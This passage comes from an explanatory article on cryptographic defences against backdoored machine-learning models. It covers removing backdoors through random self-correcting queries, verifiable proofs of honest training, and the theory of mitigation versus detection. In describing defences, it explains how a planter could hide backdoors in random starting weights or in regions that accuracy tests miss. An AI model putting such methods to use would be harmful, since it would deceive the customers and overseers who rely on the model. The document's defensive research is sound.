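2. She subtracts 58 from 23, wraps around to 65, and asks for f(65). The program returns 55.
3. She adds the two answers and gets 61, because f(58) + f(65) = f(58 + 65) = f(23) when only the last two digits count.

The numbers 58 and 65 are each random, since every possible first number leads to a different second one. Each query therefore has only a 10% chance of hitting a bad input, whichever inputs the planter chose, and both answers are right at least 80% of the time. If the defender repeats this 21 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, she is wrong at most about 0.1% of the time. She doesn't need to know whether the program's answer for 23 was wrong.

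Removal gives the customer a different kind of security than detection does. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a removal method secure if it produces essentially the same result from every sufficiently accurate model. Whichever of those models the planter chooses, the customer ends up using almost the same answers. She can test the model's accuracy herself, so she only has to trust an assumption about the task. In the game by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chose the source of inputs and the trigger was random. Here, the attacker can choose the input but not the source of the data.

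### From whole numbers to a regression model

Most models take measurements that don't wrap around. If every feature lies between 0 and 100, subtracting a random input from the suspicious one may give negative numbers, on which the model is unreliable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input.

Suppose a bank's model sets credit limits, and the correct limit is a linear function of an applicant's features. For one application containing the backdoor trigger, the model outputs $50,000. The defender draws a random line through that application and queries two other points on it. The model returns $6,400 at a distance of 4 from the application and $6,500 at a distance of 5. The limit rises by $100 per unit, so the limit for the application itself should be $6,000. She repeats this with other lines and takes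 the median, which a few estimates from corrupted points can't shift far.

She has to strongly favour distant points when choosing the second point on each line, so that each query on its own looks like an ordinary random input. If the second point were equally likely to fall anywhere along the line, it would land in the half nearer the application half the time. With 100 features, ordinary inputs almost never lie that close. If the possible inputs fill a ball centred on the application, only 0.5¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁻³⁰, lie within half the radius. A planter could therefore corrupt that whole inner region without affecting measured accuracy.

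This protection makes the estimate less precise. Both points tend to lie close together near the far end of the line, so small errors in the model's answers turn into large errors in the estimate for the application. In the example above, if one answer is $10 too low and the other $10 too high, the estimate is wrong by $90. With n features, the error grows by a factor proportional to n. To guarantee a limit within $100 for 100 features, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within 5 cents on most inputs.

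Within that margin, the planter keeps some control and could, for example, raise a favoured client's limit by nearly $100. An improved version compares the model's answers with some fresh labelled examples and subtracts the systematic error. This removes the bias on average if the noise in the true labels is harmless. The error then grows by a factor of about n⁰·⁹, which for 100 features is 63 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

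### Which tasks the method covers

The same approach works when the correct answer is a polynomial of degree d. The defender queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through them.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also treat yes-or-no problems in which the correct answer is a "τ-heavy" function of n entries, each +1 or −1. Any function of such entries is a weighted sum of parities, and it is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least τ. A planter who changes the output on very few inputs can't change these weights much. The defender can therefore find the parities with large weights using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which only needs queries to the suspicious model. She then measures their weights again on labelled examples and builds a new classifier from them.

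In the table, s is a security parameter that controls the chance of failure. The costs leave out constant factors.

| Correct labels are close to | Accuracy the supplied model needs | Queries to the model | Fresh labelled examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n features | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs | s per input | None | An answer within δ |
| A polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(nd²)ᵈ on all but a 1/(20d) share of inputs | ds per input | None | An answer within δ |
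| A τ-heavy yes-or-no function | At most a (τ/12)² share of errors | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | Polynomial in 1/τ and s | A complete clean classifier |

The accuracy requirements are strict. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 features, the factor (nd²)ᵈ is 729 million. Training from scratch requires estimating 176,851 coefficients, which may be easier than obtaining a model that accurate. For a linear function, the customer can train her own model with only about as many labelled examples as there are features, so the method saves much only if such examples are scarce.

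The τ-heavy functions include shallow decision trees. A tree of depth 3 has τ = 1/4, so the supplied model may be wrong on at most about four inputs in 10,000. For trees of depth 10, τ is about 0.002, and the limit falls to about three errors in 100 million. To confirm with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit, the customer would need to test it on more than 100 million labelled examples without finding an error. In theory, cleaning still takes less computation than learning. For trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, cleaning takes polynomial time, while the standard learning method takes about n^(log n) steps. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn even a simpler class from random examples.

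These assumptions concern the correct labels, and the supplied model can be of any kind, including a forest or a neural network. The defender needs only black-box access, so obfuscating the model doesn't stop her.

### Why it doesn't work for every task

These results all assume that inputs are uniformly distributed over a known set, such as all combinations of +1 and −1, but real loan applications and photographs are not distributed this way. The results also require a rule that connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Linear functions have such a rule, but nobody has found a comparable one for deciding what a photograph shows.

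Some tasks have no such rule. Suppose a coin toss decides each input's label. The model's answers for a million inputs then give no information about the next input's label. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a removal method using k labelled examples and q queries is no better here than a learner with about 2(k + q) labelled examples, as long as k and q are both small compared with the number of possible inputs. Removal therefore has no real advantage over training from scratch.

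Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman that applies to more realistic classes of functions. It implies that a learner that must cope with every possible source of inputs gains almost nothing from choosing its queries instead of using random labelled examples. In that case, even an honest model would be of little help in training a new one. They describe their own results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might eventually work on practical models.

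### Proving that the training was honest

A customer could also try to prevent the provider from planting a backdoor. She specifies the data and the training procedure, and the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that they produced the model. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training.

The proof must also cover the random numbers, since a planter can hide a secret in the random starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The customer can supply the random numbers herself, the provider can prove that it drew them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them jointly.

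Two parties can jointly generate the starting weights as follows. The provider chooses a string of random bits and sends the customer a sealed version, which she can't read and the provider can't later change. The customer then announces her own random bits, and the provider opens the seal. They compare the two strings position by position, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If either party chose its bits at random, the result is random, and a public formula turns it into starting weights. The customer treats a refusal to open the seal as cheating.

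| How the backdoor enters | Does the proof stop it? |
|---|---|
| The provider adds a signature check or edits the trees after training | Yes, because the delivered model no longer matches the proof |
| The provider draws the starting weights together with a secret | Yes, if the proof covers the random numbers |
| Someone has poisoned the agreed training data | No, because honest training then plants the backdoor |
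| The provider designs the training procedure itself | Not reliably, because the customer has no trusted procedure to compare it with |

The random matrices of Bogdanov and colleagues contain lists that would work as keys even when the weights are honest. But if neither party controls the weights, nobody can generate a matrix together with a key, and finding a key afterwards is as hard for the provider as for anyone else.

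Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than training the model. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the more serious limitation is that the method suits customers who lack only computing power. The bank also lacks expertise, so it would have to ask the provider which procedure to use.

### When a defender can answer but not warn

For some tasks, correcting an answer and flagging a bad input are equivalent goals. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences against an attacker who has seen a model and submits inputs designed to fool it. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the attacker's input unless the model answers it correctly. In defence by mitigation, the defender must either answer the input correctly or flag it. In both, the defender must almost never flag ordinary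 inputs, and has far fewer labelled examples than the training procedure used.

For classification, a method for detecting bad inputs can be turned into a method for mitigating them, and vice versa. A defender who can detect bad inputs returns the model's own answer along with her flag, which already counts as mitigation. A defender who can mitigate compares her answer with the model's and flags the input if they differ. Each input has only one correct label and her answer is reliable, so a disagreement indicates that the model is wrong. Either conversion adds little computation and needs no extra examples.

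The comparison fails when a question has many correct answers. Two honest language models rarely write the same text, so a difference between them is no evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task of this kind in which mitigation is possible and detection is not:

1. Every question has a difficulty level k, and a correct answer is itself a question of level at least k + √k. Answering questions up to level k takes about k labelled examples.
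2. An attacker asks the model a question, submits its answer as the next question, and continues. If the model was trained on 10,000 examples, he reaches a question it can't answer after roughly 200 rounds.
3. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted. The attacker encrypts his hard question too, so the defender can't see its level or distinguish it from the others.
4. The defender draws about √10,000, or 100, fresh examples and uses them to work out an answer without decrypting the question. Her answer is correct even though she doesn't know whether the question was an attack.

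Detection remains impossible in this task even if the detector draws many more examples than the training procedure did. The proof assumes three cryptographic tools: a form of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data (identity-based fully homomorphic encryption), short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal only that the statement is true (zk-SNARKs), and strongly unforgeable signatures. Gluch and Goldwasser describe a second version based on computing time instead of examples. This version also assumes that some computations can't be sped up by running many steps in parallel, and that one can verify a long computation as it proceeds.

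Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer, so their theorems don't apply directly to planted backdoors. They say it isn't clear that the two defences are equivalent, even for classification, when the trainer is the attacker. The same comparison does work for the linear credit model, though. The defender's corrected limit was $6,000 and the model's was $50,000, so she knows the model is badly wrong about this application, but she can't tell whether someone planted the error.
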